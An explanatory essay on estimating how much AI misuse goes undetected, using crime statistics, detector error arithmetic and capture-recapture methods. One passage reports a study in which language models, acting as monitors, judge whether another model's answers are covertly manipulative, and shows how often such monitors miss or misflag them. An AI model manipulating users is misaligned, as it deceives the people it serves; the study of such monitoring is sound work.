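# Estimating true rates of AI misuse from only the cases that get caught

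## What a count of caught misuse contains

AI misuse is use of an AI system that breaks the law or the rules of the provider, the company that runs the model for other people and can see how they use it. It includes fraud, malware, sexual images of children, covert propaganda and the unauthorised copying of one company's model by another. Providers, child-protection hotlines and public databases of AI incidents publish counts of the misuse they have found. These counts cover only caught cases, the instances of apparent misuse that a detector, person or institution noticed and recorded. Nobody directly observes the true amount of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, found no comprehensive and reliable statistics on how often harm from AI-generated fakes occurs. Most of the evidence on such harm comes from incident databases.

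Criminologists have the same difficulty, and they call offences that happen but are never recorded the *dark figure*. Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, defined it relative to a source, as whatever counts as crime by some criterion but is absent from the statistics of the agency whose data one is using. An offence can therefore be part of one agency's dark figure but appear in another's statistics. This matters for AI because many institutions keep separate records.

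### From the act to the published number

*Registered and Non-Registered Crime* (Buikhuisen, 1975), written for the Dutch Ministry of Justice, identifies four points at which an offence can drop out of the national crime tables. The victim may not realise that an offence took place, the victim may be unwilling to tell the police, the police may not register the report, or the record may not reach the statistics office. A case of AI misuse must pass through five steps to appear in a published count: someone must be able to see the act, a person or a program must flag it, a reviewer must confirm it, an institution must record it, and the institution must publish the record.

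The owner of one account on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, killed eight people in British Columbia on 10 February 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI described how it had handled the account in June 2025.

The account ran on OpenAI's own service, so the company could see the conversations. Plenty of misuse isn't visible to a provider in this way. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers who do so work beyond any oversight. Even on hosted services, each provider sees only part of the activity. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat actors combine AI with websites and social media accounts and may use different models at different stages of an operation. Sometimes another company notices misuse before the provider does.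 OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to help run investment and romance scams, which OpenAI began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp. Victims can see the harm too, but many keep quiet about fraud out of embarrassment.

OpenAI's automated system then flagged the account. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a similar system at another provider. Anthropic runs several classifiers, which are versions of its model Claude that each watch for a specific kind of violation. It also compares the digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material and takes reports from users. Misuse will mostly go undetected if no classifier covers it, it involves no image in these databases, and no user reports it. Even where a classifier does apply, its output is less definite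 than a flag suggests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study that estimates how much web text is machine-written, treats a detector's score as a noisy measurement of something hidden rather than as a label.

Human reviewers at OpenAI confirmed that the account had breached the usage policy, and the company banned it. They did not find credible and imminent planning, the threshold for telling the police, so OpenAI did not refer the case. Some systems ban users without human review. The OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) describes a fault on the chat platform Discord that mistook harmless pictures, including ones of spreadsheets and chessboards, for harmful content and banned their owners between May and July 2026. A count of Discord's bans for those months would include more than 8,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

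Some reported cases are never recorded, and others are recorded under the wrong heading. Buikhuisen cites a survey of victims of aggression in which the police had not recorded a quarter of the cases that victims reported to them. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), a paper on the mismatch between deepfake detectors and real harm, notes that the FBI's internet crime centre used to count voice-cloning fraud as business email compromise. The published figures include those frauds, but readers cannot identify them as AI misuse.

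The last step depends on a rule about what to publish. The ChatGPT account adds one to a count of banned accounts and nothing to a count of police referrals. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had since changed its rules and that the same messages would now have gone to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026). The new rules would therefore add one referral without any change in the user's behaviour or the detector.

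Each step keeps only a share of the cases that reach it, so multiplying the shares gives the fraction of all cases that end up in the count. Epidemiologists use this to estimate total infections from reported ones. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014) draw a pyramid with all infections at the base and officially reported ones at the tip. In their example, 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and 55% of those who seek care are reported. The reports therefore include 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.55, or about 30%, of all infections, and 1,000 reported cases represent nearly 3,400 infections. The method requires measuring each share separately, among the cases that reached that step. For infections, researchers can go into the community, test people and ask whether they saw a doctor.

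Some kinds of cases are also more likely to go uncounted than others. In the Dutch survey that Buikhuisen used, 92% of car theft victims told the police, compared with 34% of victims of aggression in the street. Among burglary victims, the share rose from 81% when the loss was under 100 guilders to 100% when it was over 1,500, though the last group had only 15 people. The burglaries in police files were therefore costlier, on average, than burglaries as a whole. Biderman and Reiss thought this selection mattered more than the size of the gap between recorded and actual crime. They argued that the main question about any new way of uncovering hidden crime is which cases it picks out. The misuse a provider catches will likewise over-represent whatever its classifiers are built to detect, and any description of "the typical misuser" based on those cases will have the same bias.

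### The counting identity

A count gains cases as well as losing them, because detectors flag innocent use. Two numbers describe a detector. Its *detection rate* (also called sensitivity or recall) is the share of real misuse that it catches. Its *false positive rate* is the share of innocent use that it wrongly flags. Together they fix the size of the count:

**flagged count = (true cases × detection rate) + (innocent units × false positive rate)**

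Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 10,000 of them are misused. The *prevalence*, or true rate, is 0.1%. The detector catches 20% of the misused accounts, or 2,000. It wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 9,990,000 accounts, but that adds 9,990, for a total of 11,990 flagged accounts. Its *precision*, the share of flagged accounts that are misused, is 2,000 out of 11,990, or about 17%.

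The detector missed 8,000 of the 10,000 misused accounts. Its count of 11,990 consists of the 2,000 it caught and 9,990 innocent accounts that it flagged. Someone who compared only the count with the true total might wrongly conclude that the detector finds nearly everything. The two numbers are close by coincidence, and a different false positive rate would have changed the count.

Changes over time are just as hard to read. Each row below the first alters one thing and leaves everything else as it was:

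| What changes | Misused accounts caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Flagged count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 9,990 | 11,990 |
| Misuse doubles, to 20,000 accounts | 4,000 | 9,980 | 13,980 |
| The detection rate doubles, to 40% | 4,000 | 9,990 | 13,990 |
| The false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.12% | 2,000 | 11,988 | 13,988 |

In all three cases, an outsider sees the count rise by about 2,000 and can't tell whether misuse doubled, the detector became twice as good at catching it, or the detector began wrongly flagging slightly more innocent use. For example, drink-driving cases registered by Dutch police rose from 76 per 100,000 inhabitants in 1972 to 124 in 1975, and Buikhuisen attributed the rise mainly to police searching harder after a new alcohol law took effect.

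Low precision is normal when the thing sought is rare. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested language models as judges of whether another model's answer was covertly manipulative. That is a fault in a model and not misuse by a user, but the arithmetic carries over. Their formula for precision is the first term of the identity divided by the whole:

precision = (detection rate × prevalence) ÷ (detection rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

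When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was told which kind of manipulation to look for, it caught 82% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones. On a test set where half the answers are manipulative, those rates mean that 88% of the flagged answers are manipulative. That share falls to 7% if one answer in a hundred is manipulative, and below 1% if one in a thousand is. It is also hard to improve both rates at once. Without a hint about the kind of manipulation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 missed 2% of the manipulative answers but flagged 66% of the clean ones, while OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulative answers and flagged 3% of the clean ones.

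Human review can raise precision. Suppose reviewers check the 11,990 flagged accounts and uphold 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. About 2,300 accounts remain, 1,800 of them real, and precision rises to 78%. However, the reviewers have wrongly cleared 200 misused accounts, and they never see the 8,000 that the detector missed. The provider could accurately publish either 11,990 accounts flagged or 2,300 accounts confirmed, although the amount of actual misuse is the same in both cases.

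### Units and exposure

A count of caught misuse also depends on what is treated as one case. If a provider catches a scam network that runs 50 accounts and sends 10,000 messages, it has found one case, 50 or 10,000, depending on the *unit of count*. If the provider then starts closing the network's accounts faster, and the scammers open 150 more to send the same messages, the count of accounts quadruples while the counts of networks and messages don't change.

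Counts of real misuse vary even more with the unit. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies extracted Claude's abilities to train their own models. This activity can be counted as three campaigns, about 24,000 accounts, or over 16 million exchanges. DeepSeek ran one of the three campaigns but accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, so its share of the misuse also depends on the unit. Anthropic also found that such operations replace each banned account with a new one, so a persistent offender can raise the count of bans indefinitely.

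Providers count misuse in different units. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts networks, over 40 of them since February 2024, whereas Anthropic's headline figure is banned accounts. A single company may also change units from one period to the next. Anthropic (2026) gave its child-safety figure for the second half of 2025 as 5,005 pieces of content, and Anthropic (2026) gave the figure for the following half-year as 15,079 reports. The second number is about three times the first, but a report may cover several pieces of content, so the ratio does not measure growth.

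Counting users also hides the scale of the harm each one causes. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes one subscriber who used Claude to build a system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. A table of accounts would count him once, the same as a teenager who tried to cheat a dating site.

A rate is a count divided by the *exposure*, the amount of use in which misuse could have occurred. Suppose the provider in the example grows from 10 million accounts to 20 million while misused accounts rise from 10,000 to 15,000. Misuse has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 0.1% to 0.075%. A police force that has to handle the cases needs the total, while someone judging whether the service has become safer per user needs the rate. For this reason, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a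 report on insuring AI systems, compares an index of incidents with an index of usage. Providers' own pages often omit the exposure. For example, Anthropic gives the number of accounts it banned in the first half of 2026, 11.4 million, without the number of accounts in use.

Exposure has to be in the same unit as the count. If the 10 million accounts send a billion messages in total, the scam network makes up 5 in every million accounts and 10 in every million messages. Both figures are correct, but comparing one provider's account rate with another's message rate doesn't show which has more misuse.

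Even if a provider publishes its flagged count, names the unit and gives the exposure, the identity still has three unknowns: the number of true cases, the detection rate and the false positive rate. Estimating the number of true cases therefore requires an assumption or more data. One possible assumption is that the caught share stays roughly constant, as the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet assumed about crime in the nineteenth century. The extra data could be a second list of cases, a random sample of all use, a test of the detector's errors or a survey of the people involved. The available information may not support a single figure, in which case the most anyone can state is a range. Six views of the problem differ on which extra information or assumption justifies estimating the total from the cases caught.

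## The view that caught cases follow the true total

A count that misses most misuse can still show whether misuse is growing. A rain gauge with a half-blocked funnel collects half the rain, so its readings understate how much fell, but they still double when the rainfall doubles. On this view, a count of caught cases works the same way, and nobody needs to know what share of misuse gets caught as long as that share stays the same from year to year. The method needs only the counts that institutions already publish. It also shows whether misuse is getting worse, which is what matters most to someone deciding whether to tighten a rule or hire more investigators.

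### Quetelet's constant ratio

Quetelet's *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages*, from the early 1830s, used French criminal court returns to compare how prone to crime people were at different ages. Alphonse de Candolle had already objected that such returns leave out the dark figure. Quetelet accepted this and thought the total number of crimes would probably never be known. He thought all conclusions drawn from crime statistics would be "false and absurd" unless the crimes known and judged kept a nearly constant ratio to all the crimes committed.

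He believed in the ratio mainly because he thought it would stay the same as long as its causes did. Those causes, he wrote, are how actively the justice system pursues offenders, how carefully offenders hide, how reluctant victims are to complain, and whether victims realise they have been wronged. He expected the ratio to differ between crimes. In a country with an active police force, he thought nearly every murder would come to light, though perhaps not every poisoning, while a great many thefts would stay unknown.

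He also pointed to the regularity of the records. Every year between 7,000 and 7,300 people came before the French criminal courts, which convicted 61 in every 100. The lower courts tried about 170,000 people a year and convicted 85 in every 100. Quetelet inferred that the crimes outside the records must be just as regular. This argument is weaker than the causal one, because the numbers would also be steady if the courts could only handle about 7,000 serious cases a year. Similarly, an AI provider whose reviewers can confirm 1,000 cases a week will report about 52,000 a year, whether the real total is 100,000 or a million.

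The same reasoning can be used to compare groups instead of years. French courts tried about five men aged 21 to 25 for theft for every three aged 35 to 40. Quetelet took five to three as the ratio of their propensities to steal, because he thought a theft was equally likely to escape the records at either age. That assumption holds only if older thieves were no better at avoiding arrest, and Quetelet's own list of causes includes the care that offenders take to hide.

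Quetelet was warier of comparing countries. In 1826 and 1827 the Low Countries put slightly more people on trial per inhabitant than France did, but their courts convicted a larger share of them, 84 or 85 in every 100. Counting convicts would therefore have made crime per head look 40% to 50% higher there than in France. Quetelet suggested that judges sitting without a jury might be more severe, or that prosecutors there might choose their cases more carefully. His French contemporary Guerry preferred to count people accused rather than people convicted, because he thought this was a closer guide to crimes committed. Counting at an earlier stage leaves fewer steps at which the ratio of recorded crimes to actual crimes can change.

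### The trend formula

Quetelet put his assumption into algebra in a footnote: if the same fraction of offenders is convicted in two years, then the ratio of convictions equals the ratio of offenders. A more general version lets the fraction change. Write *T* for the true total, *d* for the detection rate and *C* for the number of real cases caught, with 1 and 2 marking the two years. Then

C₁ = T₁ × d₁ and C₂ = T₂ × d₂

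and dividing the second equation by the first gives

**C₂ ÷ C₁ = (T₂ ÷ T₁) × (d₂ ÷ d₁)**

The ratio of counts equals the ratio of true totals times the ratio of detection rates. If the detection rate hasn't changed, a doubled count means doubled misuse. Otherwise, dividing the ratio of counts by the ratio of detection rates gives the change in misuse. Suppose a provider catches 1,000 cases in one year and 2,000 in the next, while its detection rate rises from 10% to 25%. The count doubled while the detection rate grew by a factor of 2.5, so the true total changed by a factor of 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8. Misuse fell by 20%, from 10,000 cases to 8,000.

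The formula uses only the ratio of the two detection rates. Someone with no idea whether a provider catches 2% of misuse or 20% may still have good grounds for thinking that the detection rate rose by no more than a quarter or fell by no more than a fifth. A doubled count would then mean that misuse grew by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.5. A large rise in the count can therefore show that misuse grew even when detection is quite uncertain, but a 10% rise within the same limits could occur even if misuse fell.

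How much better detection can raise the count depends on the starting detection rate. The rate cannot pass 100%, so if the police already find 90% of murders, better detection can raise the count by 11% at most. If a provider catches 5% of some kind of misuse, better detection could raise the count up to twentyfold. A rising count is therefore weaker evidence of a rising true total when most cases stay hidden, which is also when the dark figure matters most. Even modest improvements can raise the count substantially. If the share of cases that passes each of the five steps to a published count grows by a tenth, the count rises by 61% with no change in misuse.

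Because *C* covers only real cases, anyone whose count includes innocent users must first multiply it by that year's precision.

### Counts as records of an institution

Some sociologists reject the idea that a count is an imprecise measure of something else. Kitsuse and Cicourel (1963), in *Una nota sobre los usos de las estadísticas oficiales*, the Spanish translation of their paper on official statistics, separated the processes that produce behaviour from the processes that produce rates. Each unit in the theft statistics exists because someone defined an act as theft, classified it and recorded it. If the people who could do this don't see an act as deviant, it never enters any rate, and people counted in the same category may not have done similar things.

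Kitsuse and Cicourel were arguing with the sociologist Robert Merton, who had called official figures unreliable because layers of error separate the real rate of deviance from the recorded one. They replied that this takes the agency's own definitions for granted, since it assumes that the missing acts would have counted as deviant if officials had caught them. They proposed instead to explain the recorded rates by how organisations handle cases. For example, officials leave out some offenders they know to be guilty and relabel other offences as part of a deal. On their view, a rising rate is good evidence about the organisation that compiled it.

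This objection is stronger for AI misuse than for theft, because some AI misuse counts as misuse only because it breaks a provider's rules. When a provider forbids something it used to allow, *T* rises even if no user behaves differently. Measuring a trend between two years therefore requires the same definition of misuse in both, as well as the same detection rate.

Biderman and Reiss described two camps. "Realists" valued statistics for how completely they covered the crime that actually takes place. "Institutionalists" held that crime has a valid meaning only through society's organised, legitimate responses to it. Biderman and Reiss concluded that all crime statistics, including surveys, consist of events that some institution has defined and processed. If they are right, a survey can't simply be treated as the true total when checking police figures.

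### Police records and surveys in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the police record the crimes that reach them, while the Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a sample of residents about crimes they experienced, whether or not they reported them. According to Sky News' *Knife crime in England and Wales drops by 10%, data shows* (2026), the police recorded 3.9 million offences in 2015/16 and 5.24 million in 2025, excluding fraud and computer misuse, a rise of 34%. But ONS, the UK's statistics office, estimates from the survey that between the year to March 2016 and the year to June 2026, violence fell by 36%, theft by 27% and criminal damage by 46%. Police-recorded violence has risen steeply since 2015, so anyone who used those records to judge the trend in violence would have got its direction wrong.

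The rules for recording crime changed during this time. ONS explains that from April 2015 the police had to record crimes reported by parents, carers and professionals even if the victim did not confirm them. Between 2018 and June 2023, they counted stalking, harassment and coercive control in addition to any other crime in the same report, so a single report could add two offences to the total.

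The police also became much better at following the rules for recording crime. *How effectively do the police record crime?* (2025), a review by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, reports that forces recorded 80.5% of the crime reported to them in 2014 and 94.8% in 2023–25. For violent crime, the share rose from 66.9% to 93.6%. Police were also more likely to cancel crime records wrongly in the earlier period. HMICFRS's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* describes a check of 3,246 decisions to cancel a record, which found that one in five was wrong.

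These shares can go into the trend formula. For all crime, the recorded share grew by a factor of 94.8 ÷ 80.5, or 1.18, which accounts for about half of the 34% rise even if nobody reported any more crime. For violent crime the factor is 1.40. If violence really fell by 36%, better recording should have left the police figure about 10% lower (0.64 × 1.40 = 0.90), but the figure rose. The difference must come from the new rules, from people reporting more of what happens to them, or from violence that the survey misses. The survey leaves out children under 16 and people in institutions, and it underestimates domestic violence because victims may not disclose it to an interviewer.

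Much of this fits Kitsuse and Cicourel. ONS now calls the police figures better indicators of police activity than of crime trends. But ONS can say this only because it believes that an amount of crime exists independently of the figures and can be compared with them, which is the realist position. It trusts the survey for a reason close to Quetelet's condition, because the wording of the questions about people's experiences of crime has stayed the same since the first survey in 1982.

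The survey has problems too, as Biderman and Reiss would have expected. ONS puts the survey's response rate at 48% for the year to March 2026, far below past levels, though a review found little effect on the reliability of the estimates. The survey's separate measure of domestic abuse rose from 7.8% to 9.6% of people aged 16 and over in one year, probably in part because the questionnaire changed. Neither problem looks big enough to explain the gap for violence.

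Over shorter periods the records often do follow other measures. ONS gives these changes between the year to June 2025 and the year to June 2026:

| Offence | Change in recorded cases | Change in a separate measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knife crime | −6% | −8% (hospital admissions for assault with a sharp object) |
| Criminal damage | none | no significant change (survey) |
| Fraud reported directly to the national reporting centre | +15% | +11% (survey) |
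| Fraud reports from the industry body UK Finance | +79% | +11% (survey) |
| Robbery | +10% | no significant change (survey) |

UK Finance's reports jumped mainly because it engaged more with its members. The rise in robbery followed an April 2025 clarification of the counting rules, under which police must record a robbery whenever a shoplifter uses or threatens violence against staff. Someone who knew about both changes could have discounted these two figures and trusted the others much more.

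### Checking that the caught share held still

A provider that keeps its old data can run the same detector on both years. Take the earlier example, where the provider replaced a detector that caught 10% of misuse with one that caught 25%. If it ran both detectors on both years, and each kept its detection rate, it would find:

| | Year 1 data | Year 2 data |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 1,000 | 800 |
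| New detector | 2,500 | 2,000 |

The published counts were 1,000 and 2,000, one from each detector. Either row alone shows the true fall of 20%. But offenders adapt, so a frozen detector may catch a smaller share of this year's misuse than of last year's. If the new detector finds growth where the old one finds a decline, misuse has probably moved into forms that the old one misses.

Crime statisticians do something similar when categories change. After the number of crime classifications in England and Wales fell from 148 to 126 in 2012, they recalculated the figures back to the year ending March 2003, which was possible because the old records still existed. Recalculation cannot recover incidents that the police never recorded or conversations that a provider never logged.

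Another check is to look at categories whose detection did not change. The 2025 clarification affected robbery of businesses, which rose by about 12,500 offences, while robbery of personal property fell by about 4,300. The overall increase of 10% therefore came entirely from the category with the new rule. Actual shop robberies could still have risen, for reasons unrelated to muggings. Hospital admissions are a better comparison for knife crime, because a change in police recording can't alter them. A provider that introduces a new malware classifier could look at its fraud cases. If they rise as fast as its malware cases, the new classifier is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though growth in users or a larger review team could be.

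Outsiders can do none of this unless the institution publishes its rule changes, with dates. ONS, for instance, reports how many police forces have adopted a program that searches crime records for mentions of knives, so readers can check whether a jump in the figures coincided with the switch. Counting under both the old and new rules for a while helps even more, because it directly shows how much the new rule changes the count.

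The inspectorate's audits go furthest because they estimate the share of reported crimes that get recorded instead of assuming it, so anyone can divide the recorded count by that share. However, they cover only reported crimes. A provider could similarly have outsiders recheck a sample of its reviewers' decisions every year. It would learn whether its reviewers had become stricter, but nothing about misuse that no detector had flagged.

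## The view that overlapping lists reveal what all of them missed

Two institutions that look for the same misuse separately can compare their lists to estimate how many cases both missed. If most of one institution's cases also appear on the other's list, the two have probably found most of the cases. If the lists hardly overlap, each has probably found a small part of a much larger total. Unlike Quetelet's approach, this method estimates the total and not just its trend, and it works even if the share of cases caught changes from year to year.

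### From fish to case files

Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, explains the idea with a pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back, then later catches another 100 and finds marks on 20 of them. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish should be about a fifth of all the fish in the pond, so the pond holds about 500. Biologists call this *capture-recapture*. The method is often named after the Danish fisheries scientist Petersen, who published on young plaice in 1895, but Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, trace similar reasoning to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in the early 1660s. Quetelet recommended the method for censuses, then gave it up after de Keverberg questioned its assumptions.

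With misuse, appearing on a list takes the place of carrying a mark. Suppose an AI provider has a list of *A* = 400 scam networks, a messaging platform has a list of *B* = 300, and *m* = 60 networks are on both. The unknown total is *N*. The provider has found a share *A* ÷ *N* of all networks. If the platform's networks are neither easier nor harder for the provider to find than any others, the provider should have found the same share of them, and that share is *m* ÷ *B*. Setting the two shares equal gives

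**N = A × B ÷ m**

which here is 400 × 300 ÷ 60, or 2,000. The two lists together contain 640 different networks (400 + 300 − 60), so neither company has found the other 1,360. The overlap also gives each company's detection rate, which a single count can never show. The provider found 60 of the platform's 300 networks, or 20%, and the platform found 60 of the provider's 400, or 15%.

Small overlaps make the formula unreliable, because one match more or less changes the answer a great deal and an overlap of zero gives no answer at all. Chapman's correction adds one to each number:

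**N = (A + 1) × (B + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1**

*Bias Correction in Multiple Systems Estimation* (Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker, 2025) describes this version as essentially unbiased for two samples. It lowers the estimate in the example only slightly, from 2,000 to 1,978, but for lists of 20 and 15 cases that share three, the estimate drops from 100 to 83.

Chance also affects the overlap. With lists of 400 and 300 cases that share 60, the usual 95% margin of error on the estimated total is about 400 cases in either direction. That margin covers only luck in who gets caught, and it is valid only if the formula's assumptions hold.

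### Four assumptions

The formula works only if the set of cases stays the same during both searches, the analyst matches cases correctly, appearing on one list doesn't change the chance of appearing on the other, and every case has the same chance of being caught.

Misuse changes quickly, so the set of cases rarely stays the same for long. Suppose 2,000 scam networks are active at any time, but half of them close and are replaced by new ones between the provider's search in January and the platform's search in June. The platform's 300 networks would then include only about 30 that the provider had listed, and the estimate would be 4,000, even though only 3,000 different networks existed in the two months combined.

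Matching errors have a similar effect. If the analyst fails to recognise 20 of the 60 shared networks because they used different names on the two services, the estimate rises to 3,000. If the analyst wrongly matches 20 extra pairs, it falls to 1,500. False alarms also inflate the total, since two detectors will seldom wrongly flag the same person. If 100 of the provider's cases and 75 of the platform's are false alarms that appear on one list only, the correct calculation is 300 × 225 ÷ 60, or 1,125.

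The independence assumption fails when companies share information. Suppose 30 of the 60 shared networks reached the provider's list only because the platform sent a tip. Without the tips, the provider would have had 370 networks, 30 of them shared, and the estimate would have been 370 × 300 ÷ 30, or 3,700. The tips doubled the overlap, which made the searches seem more thorough than they were and cut the estimate almost in half.

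Enforcement can instead make the estimate too high. If a network gives up after the provider bans it, the platform may never find it. Suppose the platform therefore misses 30 networks that would otherwise have been on both lists. The estimate becomes 400 × 270 ÷ 30, or 3,600, when the true total is 2,000.

Unequal chances of capture distort the estimate most. Suppose 1,000 careless offenders each have a 50% chance of appearing on each list, and 9,000 careful ones each have a 1% chance. Each list then contains about 500 careless offenders and 90 careful ones, and about 250 careless offenders and one careful one appear on both. The formula gives 590 × 590 ÷ 251, or about 1,390, although there are 10,000 offenders. The estimate is too low because the overlap consists almost entirely of careless offenders, so the method misses nearly all the careful ones.

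The error arises because the same people are easy for both institutions to catch. If the platform instead caught 5% of both careless and careful offenders, its list would have 500 names, about 29.5 of them shared with the provider's 590, and the formula would correctly give 10,000. Making separate estimates for careless and careful offenders would also work in principle, but the two lists would share only about one careful offender. By chance that overlap could instead be zero, which would leave the formula with no answer, or two, which would halve the estimate.

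### Three or more lists

A third list makes it possible to measure some of the dependence between the other two. Take the case in which tips account for half the overlap and the true total is 3,700. Suppose a fraud hotline, working separately from both companies, records a tenth of all the networks:

| | On both companies' lists | Provider's list only | Platform's list only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
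| On the hotline's list | 6 | 34 | 24 | 306 |
| Not on the hotline's list | 54 | 306 | 216 | unknown |

The top row is complete because the hotline's list includes 306 networks that neither company found, so we can check whether the companies' lists are independent. If they were, 6 × 306 would equal 34 × 24. The first product is 2.25 times the second, so networks on one company's list are unusually likely to be on the other's. Assuming the same ratio holds in the bottom row, the unknown number is 2.25 × 306 × 216 ÷ 54, or 2,754. Adding the 946 networks on at least one list gives 3,700, the correct total despite the tips.

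Statisticians call the use of several lists *multiple systems estimation* and usually write it as a *log-linear model*. For each combination of lists, the logarithm of the expected number of cases is

**log(expected cases) = μ + the sum of α for each list in the combination + the sum of β for each pair of lists in it**

Each α reflects how many cases a list catches. Each β reflects how strongly two lists are linked, and is positive if they share more cases than independent lists would and negative if they share fewer. Cases on no list have no α or β terms, so the model estimates their expected number, the dark figure, as e to the power μ.

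The three-list calculation worked because the link between the companies' lists was the same for networks on the hotline's list as for the rest. In a log-linear model, this means there is no *three-way interaction*. Three lists provide seven observed counts, but the model has eight unknowns, so an assumption has to supply the last one. With more lists, analysts can measure three-way interactions, but they must then make a similar assumption about a more complicated interaction. Binette and Steorts point out that the observed cases can't show whether the assumption is true, because it concerns the cases that nobody observed.

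Extra lists also help little when some offenders are hard for everyone to catch. In the example of careless and careful offenders, a third list with the same capture chances raises the estimate only from about 1,390 to 1,750. Binette and Steorts calculated the error for cases that range more gradually from easy to hard to catch. When the lists together missed about three-quarters of cases and the chances of capture varied moderately, the estimates were about half the true size. Adding a third list helped considerably, but adding three more made almost no difference.

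In 1987 the statistician Anne Chao published a way to get a minimum from such data. Suppose each case has its own chance of capture, which is the same on every list. With *L* lists, *n* different cases seen, *f₁* of them on exactly one list and *f₂* on exactly two, the expected numbers satisfy

**N ≥ n + ((L − 1) ÷ L) × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)**

If many cases turn up once and few turn up twice, most cases must be hard to catch, so many others have probably escaped. For any given *f₁* and *f₂*, a mixture of easy and hard cases can only increase the number that escaped. In the careless and careful example, the two lists contain about 929 different people, 678 on one list and 251 on both. The bound again comes to about 1,390, because it always equals *A* × *B* ÷ *m* for two lists of equal size. That figure is correct as a minimum, although it was badly wrong as an estimate. Even the minimum can be too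 high if being caught once makes a second capture less likely, as when a ban drives an offender away.

### Victims of modern slavery in the UK

In 2014 Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, applied the method to modern slavery. Many victims are under someone's control, afraid of the authorities or unaware that they are victims, so an ordinary crime survey would miss them. The National Crime Agency had collected the names of 2,744 potential victims for 2013. Silverman sorted them by the kind of organisation that had come across them:

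| List | People on it | People on no other list |
|---|---|---|
| Local authorities | 94 | 54 |
| Charities and other non-governmental organisations | 567 | 463 |
| Police and National Crime Agency | 1,169 | 995 |
| Government bodies such as the Border Force | 807 | 695 |
| General public | 336 | 316 |

Only 221 people were on more than one list. The two-list formula gives very different totals depending on which two lists are used. The local authority and charity lists shared 18 people, which implies about 3,000 victims. The police and government lists shared 81, which implies about 11,600. The charity and general public lists shared only one, which implies about 190,000.

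Silverman had explanations for these differences. Local authorities refer potential victims, particularly children, to charities and the police, which increases the overlap. Reports from the public often lack the detail needed to match them with other records, which reduces it. Some charities are also reluctant to share information with the government.

He began with a model that treated the lists as independent, then added links between pairs of lists one at a time as long as they improved the fit. The final model had six of the ten possible links. The strongest positive link, between local authorities and charities, multiplied the expected number of people on both lists by 4.6. The model's μ was 9.056, so the dark figure was e to the power 9.056, or about 8,570. Adding the 2,744 known cases gave 11,313, with a 95% interval of roughly 10,000 to 13,000. The authorities therefore knew of roughly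 20% to 30% of potential victims.

Silverman called the findings tentative, but they became part of the strategy behind the Modern Slavery Act 2015. *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) presented them to a wider readership. In 2018 the Home Office still described the estimate as the most robust available.

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, argued that the interval was far too narrow. They generated 10,000 artificial datasets that resembled the UK one but had a known dark figure of 8,432. When they used all ten links between pairs of lists, 94.4% of the 95% intervals contained the true figure, close to the intended 95%. When they chose the links step by step, as Silverman had, only 39.1% did, and the average estimate of the dark figure was 12,193. Silverman had used the data to choose a model, then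 calculated the interval as if he had known the right model beforehand. With all ten links, the estimate for the real data hardly changed, but the interval widened to 6,155–20,761.

Whitehead and colleagues also objected that Silverman had assumed there were no three-way interactions. They started with a model that included all of them and removed the terms that contributed too little to the fit, which left two three-way interactions. The estimate fell to 5,552, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485 that doesn't overlap Silverman's. They thought neither way of choosing a model was clearly better.

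Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. The critics, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2020), then summarised and answered their points in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”*. The defenders thought the artificial data should have left out the four links Silverman's tests had rejected, and that the critics' reasoning would rule out statistical modelling in general. The critics replied that the method ought to work whichever links really exist.

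An analyst can partly resolve the dispute over the interval by resampling the data many times and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of links, each time. The interval then reflects uncertainty about the model. For the UK data this gives 9,300 to 14,300, and in one simulation such intervals contained the truth 90% of the time. The three-way assumption has no similar fix. Whitehead later wrote in *Discussion of The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption* that any estimate of this kind needs an assumption that nobody can test.

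Silverman himself found problems when he returned to the data in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). He tried two other published methods on the five lists, and both gave central estimates of 22,000 to 23,000. Both estimates fell to about 12,000 or less when he left out the general public's list, where matching was least reliable. A new method he developed gave 11,000 to 14,000. In Dutch data on trafficking victims, combining the two smallest of six lists raised the step-by-step estimate from about 60,000 to 146,000, although the recorded victims were the same.

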